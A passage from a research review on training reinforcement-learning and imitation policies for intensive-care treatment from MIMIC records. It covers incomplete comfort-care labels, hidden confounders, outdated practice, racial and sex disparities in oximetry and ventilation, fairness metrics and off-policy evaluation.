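The comfort-care labels in MIMIC-III are probably incomplete. *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death* identified 6,436 adults in the database who died within 30 days of entering intensive care. Even if all 973 patients labelled as comfort care were among them, they would make up only about 15%. *Risky Behavior*, a study of patients who died soon after a transfer between hospitals, found that 73.2% had moved to comfort measures first. The two groups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many comfort-care patients in MIMIC-III have no label.

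A do-not-resuscitate order is a poor sign that doctors had stopped trying to save a patient. It tells staff not to restart the heart if it stops, but the patient can still receive full treatment until then. *Unintended consequences of code status in the intensive care unit* found that patients with such orders received about as many non-surgical interventions as other patients. Removing all patients with these orders from the data would exclude many whose doctors were trying to save them.

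Doctors also limit treatment in stages, which a single time stamp cannot capture. *The value of uncertainty in critical illness*, which directly observed decisions in intensive care, describes three patients who moved from curative to comfort care. For two of them, doctors set limits on breathing support and decided not to start dialysis if it became necessary. Two patients died three days after doctors withdrew active treatment, while the third lived for another 48 days.

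An incomplete label is still better than inferring comfort care from a falling dose, as the AI Clinician's code does. Researchers could end each trajectory a few hours before the first comfort-measures entry, since staff may chart the decision after they begin to act on it. If a retrained MedDT then raised treatment as lactate rose, the palliative explanation would be much stronger. If it still lowered treatment, the cause could be unlabelled patients or something else, and researchers would have to read the notes to find out.

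### What the doctor saw and the program did not receive

Clinicians know things that the program's state omits, such as a family's decision or signs at the bedside. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign advises doctors to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, including signs such as mottled skin and an ashen appearance, but the 40 or so numbers that usually make up the state do not describe the skin. For patients in unstable shock, it may be right to start a vasopressor immediately, together with the fluid.

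Suppose that 100 patients have exactly the same measurements, but 40 of them have mottled skin. The invented survival rates are:

| Skin | Patients | Survival with norepinephrine | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled | 40 | 80% | 50% |
| Normal | 60 | 80% | 90% |

The doctor examines every patient and gives norepinephrine only to those with mottled skin. 32 of the treated patients and 54 of the untreated patients survive, for a total of 86.

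A cloning program has no information about the skin, so it learns that clinicians give norepinephrine with a probability of 0.4. If it chooses at random with that probability, then on average it treats the right number of patients, but 24 of the 40 who need the drug go without it and 24 who would do better without it receive it. About 76 patients survive. If the program always recommends the most common choice, nobody receives the drug and 74 survive.

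More data would not help, because 0.4 is the correct probability for this state. Offline reinforcement learning does no better. In the records, 80% of treated patients and 90% of untreated patients survived, so a program that compares outcomes would also withhold the drug from everyone. Treating everyone would save 80 patients, more than either program does, but no program could learn this from the records because every patient with mottled skin was treated.

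Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when copying can match an expert who had more information. They start from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. For an action *X* and an outcome *Y*, they ask whether there is a set of recorded variables *Z*, available to the program when it acts, such that

*Y* ⊥ *X* | *Z*, in the diagram without the arrows that leave *X*

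The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Removing the arrows takes away the treatment's own effect, so the condition requires that no other link between the choice and the outcome remains once *Z* is known. If such a set exists, a program that copies the probabilities *P*(*X* | *Z*) will do as well as the expert on average. If none exists, no method is guaranteed to succeed based on the diagram alone.

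Mottled skin violates the condition because it influences both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival. A doctor's habit of starting norepinephrine early does not violate it if that doctor's patients are no sicker than other doctors' patients. Hidden differences between doctors therefore harm copying much less than hidden differences between patients.

Zhang and colleagues use a driving example to show how bad the loss can be. A program learns when to accelerate from drone footage of cars, but the drivers also react to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone cannot film. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always makes the right choice, but without the tail light that choice looks random. The program therefore chooses at random and is right half the time.

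A missing cue matters less if other recorded variables contain the same information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who responds to car horns and a program that has no microphone. Whether a horn sounds depends entirely on the positions of the surrounding cars, so with cameras on all sides the program can work out when the driver would have heard one and copy the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, it again succeeds only half the time. In intensive care, lactate and urine output probably contain part of what the skin shows, so the real loss would be smaller than in the table above.

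Kumor and colleagues also consider sequences of decisions, where the program's early choices affect the patient's later state. Their condition must hold for each decision, working backwards from the last, assuming the program also makes all the later ones. A later decision can sometimes cancel an earlier mistake. For example, a wrong starting dose of norepinephrine may do little harm if the next decision adjusts it to the measured blood pressure, but no later decision can undo a six-hour delay in giving an antibiotic.

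Zhang and colleagues add that copying is sometimes possible even when the condition fails, by using the probabilities in the data as well as the diagram. But both approaches need a correct diagram of why doctors act as they do. No one can confirm from the records that the diagram is complete, because the factors it might omit are also missing from the records.

### Practice that has changed

A program trained on MIMIC-III copies doctors who worked between 2001 and 2012. The review *Sepsis* describes a shift in treatment over the past two decades from largely supportive care towards a structured, evidence-based approach. HealthDay's *Guidelines released for management of sepsis in adults, children* (2026) reports that the latest Surviving Sepsis guidelines for adults came out on 23 March 2026. Of their 129 statements, 46 are new.

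The choice of vasopressor is one example of a change in practice. *Effect of norepinephrine, vasopressin, and dopamine for survivals of the elderly* compares three regimens, one of them dopamine, in MIMIC-III patients aged 65 or over with sepsis and heart failure. The 2026 guidelines recommend norepinephrine over dopamine as the first drug and rate the certainty of the evidence as high. A program with a separate action for each drug would learn to give some patients dopamine. The usual 25-action grid prevents this only because it converts dopamine into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. However, the outcomes of patients who received dopamine still affect the program's estimate of what a vasopressor does.

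Clinicians were slow, for example, to change the size of the breaths they set on ventilators. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, a trial published in 2000 showed that a tidal volume (breath size) of 6 mL per kilogram reduces deaths. The 2026 guidelines recommend this volume over anything above 10, again with high certainty. The trial appeared before the first patient entered MIMIC-III, yet VentAI, the ventilator program described earlier, chose volumes between 5 and 7.5 about three times as often as the recorded clinicians did, so many of them must have used other volumes, probably larger ones. Some of their patients did not have ARDS, and for them the guidelines accept up to 8. But a program that copied these clinicians would also copy their delay in adopting the trial's result.

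Using the older blood pressure target in older patients is less clearly an error. A program that had learned to aim for at least 65 mmHg in everyone would start norepinephrine in a 78-year-old with a pressure of 62, which is acceptable under the new advice. But the evidence for the lower target is of low certainty, so it would be premature to call the older practice wrong.

Researchers cannot discard the earliest records in MIMIC-III, because the dataset hides the calendar year. MIMIC-IV is more recent, but standards have changed again since its records end. According to *Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis*, the 2021 guidelines weakly favoured albumin, a protein-based fluid, but the 2026 guidelines favoured crystalloids alone. Albumin may still help in septic shock, according to the same analysis, so the advice may change again. Gottesman and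 colleagues warn that if treatment standards change, a learned policy may fail as soon as a year later, even in the hospital that supplied the data.

### Does copying many doctors average out their mistakes?

The best argument for imitation is that a program can combine the judgment of many clinicians. Suppose a situation has two possible treatments, and the records contain the choices of 25 clinicians, each of whom independently chooses the right treatment 80% of the time. The most common choice will be wrong only if at least 13 of them were wrong, which has a probability of about 0.04%. A program that recommends the most common choice is therefore far more reliable than the individual clinicians, but one that chooses each treatment with the same probability as they did will still be wrong 20% of the time.

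Imitation also protects against strange advice. For the heart surgery patient described earlier, the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended a rare and aggressive treatment, but a cloning program would have recommended the usual small volume of fluid and no vasopressor. Similarly, Gottesman and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be most reliable when it refines existing practice, because more of the recorded patients are then relevant.

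The averaging argument fails when most doctors make the same mistake. If 60% of them choose wrongly, perhaps because they learned the same outdated rule, the most common choice in 25 decisions is wrong about 85% of the time, and in 200 decisions more than 99% of the time. A larger database then makes the program repeat the mistake more consistently.

In Festor and colleagues' study of hazardous decisions, clinicians left very low blood pressure largely untreated more often than not. A program that was given only the fact that the pressure was very low, and that recommended the most common choice, would leave every such patient largely untreated. Real programs receive more information, and some of the clinicians' decisions were probably reasonable. But a program that recommends the most common choice will repeat an error for every similar patient, even if only slightly more than half of clinicians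 make it.

The assumption that doctors choose independently is also doubtful. Colleagues in one hospital train together and follow the same protocols. One doctor may be responsible for many consecutive steps of a patient's stay, so the 25 choices might reflect the judgment of only three or four people.

Doctors sometimes treat patients differently without any of them being wrong, or at least without anyone knowing which of them is. The guidelines find insufficient evidence on methylene blue, a rescue drug for septic shock that does not respond to other treatment. When the panel's experts described their own practice, 69% never or almost never used it, 23% sometimes did, 6% usually did and 1.5% almost always did. A program that copied their most common choice would never recommend the drug and would not show its user that experts disagree.

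### Filtering by outcome

Training only on patients who survived is an imperfect way to filter out bad decisions. It should remove most comfort care, since few patients who receive it leave hospital alive, but it also removes most of the sickest patients, whose records are the most important for a program that treats septic shock. The survivors' records still include bad decisions that patients happened to survive, and the program can't learn from good decisions that failed to save a patient.

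The filter does not solve the problem of hidden information either. Among the 86 survivors in the mottled-skin example, 32 received norepinephrine, so the learned probability of giving it falls from 40% to 37%. It falls even though the doctor's choices were all correct, because the patients who received the drug were sicker and less likely to survive. The filter also does not remove shared errors, because the survivors received the same late or outdated treatment as everyone else.

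MedDT already had a milder version of this remedy. Its inputs include the total reward still to come, so a user can enter a high value to get the doses that went with good outcomes. In Ren and Liao's audits, MedDT still lowered treatment as lactate rose, but this is only weak evidence against the approach because they do not specify what reward they entered.

### Hiding past treatments

Ren and Liao blame MedDT's behaviour on its access to previous doses, and they removed these from HCT-RL's inputs. They had good reason to, because repeating the last treatment predicts the next one so well that a program may learn little else. Such a program would continue a withdrawal of treatment that had already begun.

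However, even with the earlier doses hidden, the program still trains on records of dying patients in which lactate rises, blood pressure falls and the next dose is low. Without those earlier doses, it may even be worse at distinguishing patients whose doctors have been withdrawing treatment from those whose doctors are still trying to save them. HCT-RL's better results may therefore come from other parts of its design.

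One of those parts gives an action less weight in the value estimates the more often clinicians chose it in similar patients. Ren and Liao intend this to reduce the influence of treatment withdrawal. But the weight depends on how common an action is, not on why clinicians chose it, so where withdrawal is rarer than continued treatment, the method gives withdrawal more weight.

Past treatments also help to reveal what the doctor saw. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert knew about from those that nobody knew about. It argues that a program can infer something about the first kind from the patient's history. If a doctor started norepinephrine four hours ago at a blood pressure that seemed acceptable, the doctor had probably noticed something else, such as the look of the patient's skin. The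 method also uses the history to deal with the second kind, by separating a real effect from a false link. It did better than earlier causal imitation methods in simulated control tasks.

Hiding past treatments from the program also hides how sick some patients are. A patient with a blood pressure of 65 mmHg on a high dose of norepinephrine is in great danger, while one with the same pressure and no drug may be recovering. A program without the current dose cannot tell them apart. It seems better to keep the doses in the state, remove records labelled as comfort care, and report separately how well the program predicts changes of treatment.

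### Checking against guidelines

Checking a program's recommendations against clinical guidelines can catch errors that nearly all the recorded doctors made, because the guidelines come from outside the records. These checks work best where the guidelines are specific and well supported. For example, a simple rule can flag a tidal volume above 10 mL per kilogram in a patient with ARDS, or a recommendation to start with dopamine.

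Much of the advice is weaker. Azevedo and colleagues note critics' worry that protocols based mostly on expert consensus may not suit every patient and may discourage individual judgment. Researchers who train a program to follow such advice replace the habits of one hospital's doctors with the consensus of a panel, which can also be wrong. They also have to keep the checks up to date. Ren and Liao based their audits on the 2021 guidelines, and a check with the older blood pressure target would mark a program as unsafe for accepting a pressure of 62 in a 78-year-old.

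Guidelines also assume that the aim is to keep the patient alive. A rule that requires a vasopressor whenever blood pressure falls below 55 would be wrong for someone who has chosen comfort care, so a hospital using such a rule would need a reliable record of that choice.

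## Do the records contain unequal treatment, and does the program learn it?

Some errors in the records affect certain groups of patients more than others. Women on ventilators receive oversized breaths more often than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic patients in MIMIC-IV received less oxygen than White patients. A program that copies clinicians will copy these differences, while one that learns from outcomes corrects them only under favourable conditions. Very few studies have measured how learned policies affect these differences in intensive care.

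### Breath size, time on the ventilator, and oxygen

Unequal treatment is best documented for the size of the breaths that ventilators deliver. Swart, Deliberato and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of sex on use of low tidal volume ventilation*, studied 8,207 patients from MIMIC-III and eICU who had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. Between 2001 and 2015, the share of patients with low tidal volumes (at most 8 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight) rose from 5% to 50% among women and from 12% to 78% among men.

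Ideal body weight is a stand-in for lung size, which depends on height and sex but not on fat. The formulas, with height in centimetres, are:

women: 45.5 + 0.9 × (height − 152.4)

men: 50 + 0.9 × (height − 152.4)

The most common setting on the first day was 500 mL for women and 600 mL for men. For a woman of 160 cm, whose ideal weight is 52.3 kg, 500 mL is 9.6 mL per kilogram of ideal weight, while for a man of 175 cm, 600 mL is 8.5 mL per kilogram. Relative to actual weight, women and men received the same median volume, 6.4 mL per kilogram, so staff may have judged size by weight or used round numbers.

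When Swart and colleagues accounted for height, weight and round-number settings, sex made almost no further difference (−0.7 percentage points, 95% interval −3.8 to 2.5). *Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation* reached the same conclusion for 798 patients with ARDS in Aachen. But *Disparities in Lung-Protective Ventilation in the United States* found that height explained much but not all of the gap, and that underinsured patients also received protective volumes less often. *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation* likewise found separate effects of sex and height. The disagreement matters because measuring height correctly would fix only the part of the gap that height explains.

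At the end of life, the difference is reversed, and Black patients receive more treatment. In *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018) selected MIMIC-III admissions that ended in death or discharge to a hospice or skilled nursing facility. These included 1,214 admissions of Black patients and 9,987 of White patients. Among those who received ventilation, the median time on the ventilator was 832 minutes longer for Black patients (p = 0.005). Their median time on vasopressors was about 200 minutes longer, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

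These comparisons did not adjust for age or illness, and the Black patients were younger (about 71, against 78). More than half of each group were discharged alive to a nursing facility, so "end of life" is a loose description. Boag and colleagues suspect that mistrust between families and doctors delays the move to comfort care. They built a mistrust score from charted details such as agitation and restraints. When they split patients by this score, the gap in ventilator time was much larger, at 2,580 minutes. But patients on ventilators are often agitated or restrained because of the tube, so the score may partly measure ventilation.

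In *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation*, Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) used MIMIC-IV and found that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less supplemental oxygen than White patients. Ganga reports in *Health Care Disparities* that race no longer predicted the amount of oxygen given once the team controlled for errors in the device that measures blood oxygen, which is evidence that these errors contributed to the gap.

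### How a wrong reading becomes a wrong policy

That device, the pulse oximeter, estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin. An arterial blood sample is more accurate, but Harvard Medical School notes that taking one is uncomfortable and staff cannot do it as often. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported that oximeters read too high more often in Black patients than in White patients, and later studies had similar results.

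*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* compared oximeter readings with true oxygen saturation in 24,504 patients with COVID-19. Low oxygen was considered hidden if the true saturation was below 88% while the oximeter read 92% to 96%. Hidden low oxygen occurred in 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of White patients. The rates were lower in an intensive care study by Henry and colleagues, summarised in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, at 6.2% for Black and 3.6% for White patients. In both studies, the error also affected White patients, but less often.

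The following two patients are invented. Both have the same true saturation, and their doctor increases oxygen whenever the reading is below 90%.

| | Patient with lighter skin | Patient with darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| True saturation | 87% | 87% |
| Oximeter reading | 88% | 93% |
| Doctor's action | increases oxygen | leaves it unchanged |
| Training example | at 88%, increase | at 93%, leave unchanged |

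The doctor follows the same rule for both patients, but the second does not get the oxygen she needs. A cloning program learns from her record that a reading of 93% requires no action. In the hospital, it receives readings from the same kind of device and repeats the undertreatment. A test against held-out records would count its advice as correct.

Learning from outcomes does not necessarily solve this. Suppose that among patients with a reading of 93%, extra oxygen raises survival by 12 percentage points for those with hidden low oxygen and lowers it by 1 point for the others, because too much oxygen is toxic. Suppose also that 5% of 1,000 White patients and 10% of 100 Black patients have hidden low oxygen. The average effects of extra oxygen are:

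White patients: 0.05 × 12 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.35 points

Black patients: 0.10 × 12 − 0.90 × 1 = +0.30 points

All patients: 0.055 × 12 − 0.945 × 1 = −0.29 points

A program that is not given each patient's group would withhold the oxygen from everyone with this reading, because that is the best single rule, even though it is wrong for the Black patients.

The error also affects when a patient's intensive care record begins. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups* examined 748 adults with COVID-19 as they were transferred to intensive care. Their oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but the median arterial saturation was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in Black or mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian or Pakistani patients. If doctors transferred everyone at the same oximeter reading, the darker-skinned patients arrived sicker, and their records lack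 the earlier hours when treatment might have helped most.

### Why deleting race does not cure it

In the oxygen example, the program makes the error without receiving the patient's race, so deleting race from its inputs cannot help. Adding race would let it learn two rules, although race is a crude substitute for skin colour.

Where clinicians treat groups differently, a program can often infer a patient's group from other inputs. *Bias in vital signs?* tested how well programs could predict ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.72 when saturation came from an oximeter and 0.60 when it came from arterial blood, because the oximeter's error gives a clue to the patient's ethnicity.

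Free text contains more clues to a patient's race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes and trained models to tell Black patients from White patients. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 on notes from a New York hospital. When the team also removed the 25 most predictive words for each group, the AUROC on MIMIC-III was still 0.73. Some of the clues were illnesses that are more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. Others may reflect differences in care. For example, the words "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were associated with White patients. Nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin, which would give a program that reads the notes less information about the skin of Black patients.

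Doctors could not reliably check redacted notes for clues to a patient's race by reading them. When Adam and colleagues showed ten such notes to 42 physicians, the physicians guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

The team then simulated what a program would do with such clues. They used the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, randomly made half of them eligible for an imaginary treatment, and assigned it more often to eligible White patients. A program trained on the redacted notes and each patient's eligibility reproduced part of the bias. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data became a gap of 3 points in its recommendations, and a gap of 30 points became nearly 10. The gaps probably shrank because the program could not infer race perfectly. The simulation shows how bias can pass through redacted data, but it does not estimate the bias for any real drug.

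Removing sex, height and weight from the program's inputs may help more with breath size. A program that chooses volumes per kilogram of ideal body weight would then have less information it could use to give women larger breaths. It would still copy the average excess in the records, though, and other measurements may reveal sex indirectly.

### Equal agreement can hide unequal care

A common check is whether a program is equally accurate in every group. This is informative when the program predicts an outcome such as death, because what happens to the patient shows whether the prediction was right. But a program that recommends treatment is usually judged against what the clinician did, and clinicians may have treated the groups unequally.

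Suppose that 100 women and 100 men need a drug equally, and clinicians give it to 60 of the women and 80 of the men. A program that reproduces every decision has an action-matching score of 100% in both groups, but it leaves 40 women and 20 men without the drug.

*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) offers definitions that do not take clinicians as the standard. Action fairness requires the recommended treatment to be independent of a sensitive attribute *S*, such as sex or race. Value fairness instead looks at the expected outcome of the policy in each group:

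*V*_s(*π*) = E[ outcome under *π* | *S* = *s* ]

One version, max-min fairness, chooses the policy that makes the lowest of these values as high as possible. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, limit the gap between two groups to a chosen tolerance *ε*:

|*V*₀(*π*) − *V*₁(*π*)| ≤ *ε*

| Test | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal action matching | the same agreement with clinicians in every group | rewards a perfect copy of unequal care |
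| Action fairness | the same treatment pattern in every group | ignores real differences in need |
| Limited value gap | similar expected outcomes | a policy can meet it by harming the better-off group |
| Max-min fairness | the best possible outcome for the worst-off group | relies on an estimate that may come from very few patients |

Whether a policy satisfies action fairness also depends on the units. Giving everyone 500 mL per breath would satisfy it in millilitres but injure short patients. The units that matter are millilitres per kilogram of ideal weight, and giving everyone 6 mL per kilogram would satisfy it in those units. For oxygen, action fairness would forbid the two separate rules that the example above calls for.

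Value-based tests seem better suited to treatment because they concern patients' outcomes, but they are hard to carry out on old records. In Sun and Tang's sepsis study, the estimate for four-hour steps carried as much information as data from 162 patients. If 13% of them were Black, the estimate for Black patients would rest on about 21 people. With survival near 95%, its margin of error would be about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so a serious gap in survival could go undetected.

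### Fairness tests of learned policies

Nine searches (six of the preprint server arXiv, two of the medical index PubMed and one of the open web) found only three studies that use policies or goals learned from intensive care records to compare patient groups. They date from 2022 to 2024, and none shows conclusively whether a learned policy treats groups fairly.

The most direct study of this question is *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* by Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022). They rebuilt a published sepsis program on MIMIC-III and compared its advice for 74 patients with pregnancy-related codes and 370 others of similar age and the same sex. Clinicians had given the pregnancy group slightly less vasopressor. The program's advice differed less between the groups than the clinicians' decisions did. Carey and colleagues took this as a sign of fairness, because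 there is no agreed reason to treat the groups differently, but they acknowledge that 74 patients are too few for a strong conclusion. The comparison uses charts of how often each dose occurred, so it cannot show whether the same dose was equally good for both groups.

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, examined clinicians rather than a finished program. They used inverse reinforcement learning on MIMIC-IV to infer clinicians' goals, removed the half of the trajectories that departed most from the consensus, and inferred the goals again. They then calculated how much each patient would gain from consensus treatment, as measured by the inferred goals.

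Among 4,488 patients with low blood pressure, Black patients would have gained 0.0098 more than White patients (p = 0.026), on a scale where states range from −1 to 1. Single patients would have gained more than married ones, and patients on Medicaid more than those on Medicare. The 6,224 patients with sepsis showed no such differences. (The paper's introduction swaps the two conditions.) Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that sepsis has clearer guidelines, which leave less room for bias.

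The racial difference is small, and departures from the consensus had no detectable link with death in hospital. White patients made up 86% of the low-blood-pressure group, so "consensus" largely means how doctors treated White patients. Black patients may have received worse care, or care that suited needs the data do not capture.

*Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* proposes a design that could address the question more directly. Researchers would train a cloning program on one group, such as men, apply it to women, and measure how far its choices differ from the treatment the women received. A cloning program predicted clinicians' choices among 25 actions with an AUROC of 0.83, but the paper leaves measuring the distance between the policies for future work. It compares the groups only in plots of average treatment for 9,306 MIMIC-IV stays. Women generally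 received less vasopressor in these plots, which do not adjust for illness.

### Who is missing

Small numbers limit all of this research. Of the 6,224 sepsis patients in Bovenzi and colleagues' data, 4,929 were White, 812 Black, 264 Asian and 219 Hispanic. The researchers left out American Indian and Pacific Islander patients, who made up less than 1%. The AI Clinician's design has 18,750 pairs of state and action and at most 20 steps per patient, so the 812 Black patients would supply no more than 16,240 steps, or fewer than one per pair on average. The program's advice for them would be based almost entirely on other patients' records.

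The hospital treats a more varied population than the one in its intensive care data. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* analyses MIMIC-IV emergency visits in which 26.2% of patients were Black and 10.0% Hispanic, compared with 13% and 3.5% in the sepsis group. Emergency patients are younger and come with different problems, so this difference does not show that anyone was refused intensive care. But the ICU records used to train a policy include relatively few of the people who use the hospital.

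Records from one Boston teaching hospital reflect that hospital's patients and habits. Adam and colleagues found that about 10% of their MIMIC-III patients were Black, against about 20% in the New York hospital. But Boag and colleagues report that the end-of-life differences also appear in eICU, and Swart and colleagues found the sex gap in both of their databases, though its size differed. Differences in care by insurance would be harder to study in MIMIC-IV, which does not identify private plans.

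More patients do not always help, because a large group may still receive only one treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) compared the estimated effects of statins by age and sex in 44,974 stroke patients. In every group, 87% to 92% of patients received the drug, and only 22% of all patients had an estimated chance of receiving it between 10% and 90%. The other patients provide little basis for comparing treatment with no treatment.

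### Does learning from outcomes reduce inequality?

A program that compares outcomes could plausibly learn to recommend smaller breaths for women if enough women received them and did better. The state would have to describe patients accurately, the comparison between patients would have to be fair, and the reward would have to mean the same thing for everyone. Adam and colleagues cite a well-known failure in which health systems referred fewer Black patients for extra care because an algorithm used past costs as a measure of illness.

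A program that maximises the average reward can widen a gap between groups, even when the reward is sensible, because it gains most where patients are numerous or easy to help. Guo and colleagues found this with 320,120 records of reminders to collect a prescription. The program chose when to send each reminder, and the reward was whether the patient collected the medicine.

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap |
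|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded practice | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Highest average reward | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Reward with a limit on the gap | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

Both groups did better under the unrestricted policy, so it is unfair only if a wider gap matters when neither group is worse off. Limiting the gap then lowered the result for women by one point and raised it for men by two. The limit changes how much each patient counts in training. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the better-off group's weight falls to 1 − *λ* and the other group's rises to 1 + *λ* (0.8 and 1.2 when *λ* = 0.2), and *λ* keeps growing while the gap remains too large. If *λ* exceeded 1, training would actively harm the better-off group, which Guo and colleagues warn against.

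A reminder is a single decision with a quick result, so it is far easier to study than three days of septic shock. Other recent findings from outside intensive care are mixed. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) reports that a program for reducing opioid misuse that used all the data on 207 patients tended to give more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. The paper's corrected policy was not perfectly fair either, while choosing at random was perfectly fair but had a lower estimated value.

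*Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* reports more favourable results, with 12 percentage points fewer acute care events than under ordinary practice and better fairness scores across groups. In *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026), the result depends on whether costs are adjusted for baseline risk. The best discharge policy cut the racial disparity in readmission costs by at least 57% after adjustment, but unadjusted costs for African American patients were similar under every policy.

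### Remedies

Researchers should correct the measurement before changing the algorithm. For oxygen, they can use arterial values where they exist and give the program the age of each value. The fall in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.60 in *Bias in vital signs?* suggests that this correction removes much, but not all, of the racial signal. It helps least for patients who never had an arterial sample. For them, the program could recommend taking one when the oximeter reading conflicts with other signs.

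The remedy for breath size is simpler. Staff need to measure height, and the software should convert it to ideal weight and flag volumes above 8 mL per kilogram. This check would work equally well without a learned policy. In the Aachen study, 55.3% of women and 76.1% of men received volumes within the target, so the check would help both groups, but women more.

Fairness limits are worth testing in intensive care, since they seem to reduce a policy's performance little in other settings. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, set a separate safety threshold for each group. Fairness measures improved, and the policy's estimated value stayed comparable to that of the alternatives. But a limit is only as reliable as the estimates for each group, and it cannot correct a reading that is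 wrong in the same direction for most of a group's patients.

Researchers also need to report results by group, as the vasopressin study OVISS did, and to give the effective number of patients behind each result. The smallest groups will often have too few patients to tell how the policy would perform. A hospital could withhold the program's advice for those patients, which would avoid untested treatment but also deny them any benefit. It would be better to collect records from hospitals that treat more patients from these groups.

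## How is a policy judged before anyone uses it?

A patient's record contains only the outcome of the treatment she received. If a new policy would have treated her differently, nobody knows how she would have fared. Researchers want some evidence that the policy is safe before they try it on patients, so they estimate its results from old records, which is called off-policy evaluation.

Such a check is essential because a learned policy can be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to medicine. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained sepsis policies on MIMIC-III and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies favored an option with no bad results on record. Another policy,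 which could decide only when to intubate, recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians used it, because it had no other way to treat patients who needed more care. The overuse disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to the available actions.

### Reweighting the recorded patients

Weighted importance sampling gives each recorded patient a weight that depends on how likely the new policy would have been to choose her treatments, compared with the clinicians. The ratios for the separate steps multiply:

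*w*ᵢ = Πₜ *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *π*_c(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here *π* is the new policy and *π*_c the clinicians' policy. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns *G*ᵢ:

*V*(*π*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *G*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

In a given state, clinicians might start norepinephrine with probability 0.6 and give fluid alone with probability 0.4, while a new policy would choose these treatments with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each recorded decision to start norepinephrine then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each decision to give fluid alone multiplies it by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Four invented patients, each with two such decisions, would be weighted as follows:

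| Recorded treatments | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|
| norepinephrine twice | 2.25 | +100 |
| norepinephrine, then fluid alone | 0.375 | +100 |
| fluid alone, then norepinephrine | 0.375 | −100 |
| fluid alone twice | 0.0625 | +100 |

The plain average of the returns is 50, which is the clinicians' result. The weighted average is 75.5, mostly because of the first patient.

An older version of the formula divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is correct on average if the clinicians' probabilities are known, but a few very large weights can make any single estimate badly wrong. When Gottesman and colleagues tried unweighted estimators on sepsis records, the results were often many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted version always stays within that range, but the same few patients still dominate it, so it looks more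 trustworthy than it is.

Nobody knows the clinicians' probabilities exactly, so researchers estimate them by counting choices in each state or by training a behavioural cloning program. Errors in these estimates also multiply across steps. If the true probability of each recorded action is 0.6 and the program estimates 0.5, the weight is 1.2 times too large after one step and about 15 times too large after fifteen. Matsson and Johansson measured the combined error in a sepsis simulator, where they could run the policy and observe its true value. With trajectories of 15 steps and a neural network estimating the clinicians' choices, weighted importance sampling missed the true value by 0.40 on average. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, so an error of 0.40 corresponds to 20 percentage points in survival.

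### How the patients run out

Many policies are deterministic, which means that they always recommend the same action in a given state. The formula then gives a weight of zero to any patient whose doctors departed from the advice even once. If clinicians match such a policy half the time at each of 18 steps, and the matches are independent, the share of patients who match throughout is

0.5¹⁸ = 1/262,144

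The AI Clinician's 17,083 patients would supply 0.07 of a patient. If clinicians matched the policy 80% of the time, about 308 would remain.

Researchers describe how much information is left by the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²

It equals the number of patients when all the weights are the same, and it approaches 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. For the four patients in the table it is 1.75.

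Gottesman and colleagues used a more generous measure, the number of patients with nonzero weight. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. The team also tested a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action, which is as close to ordinary practice as a deterministic policy can be. Even under that policy, only 167 patients had nonzero weight.

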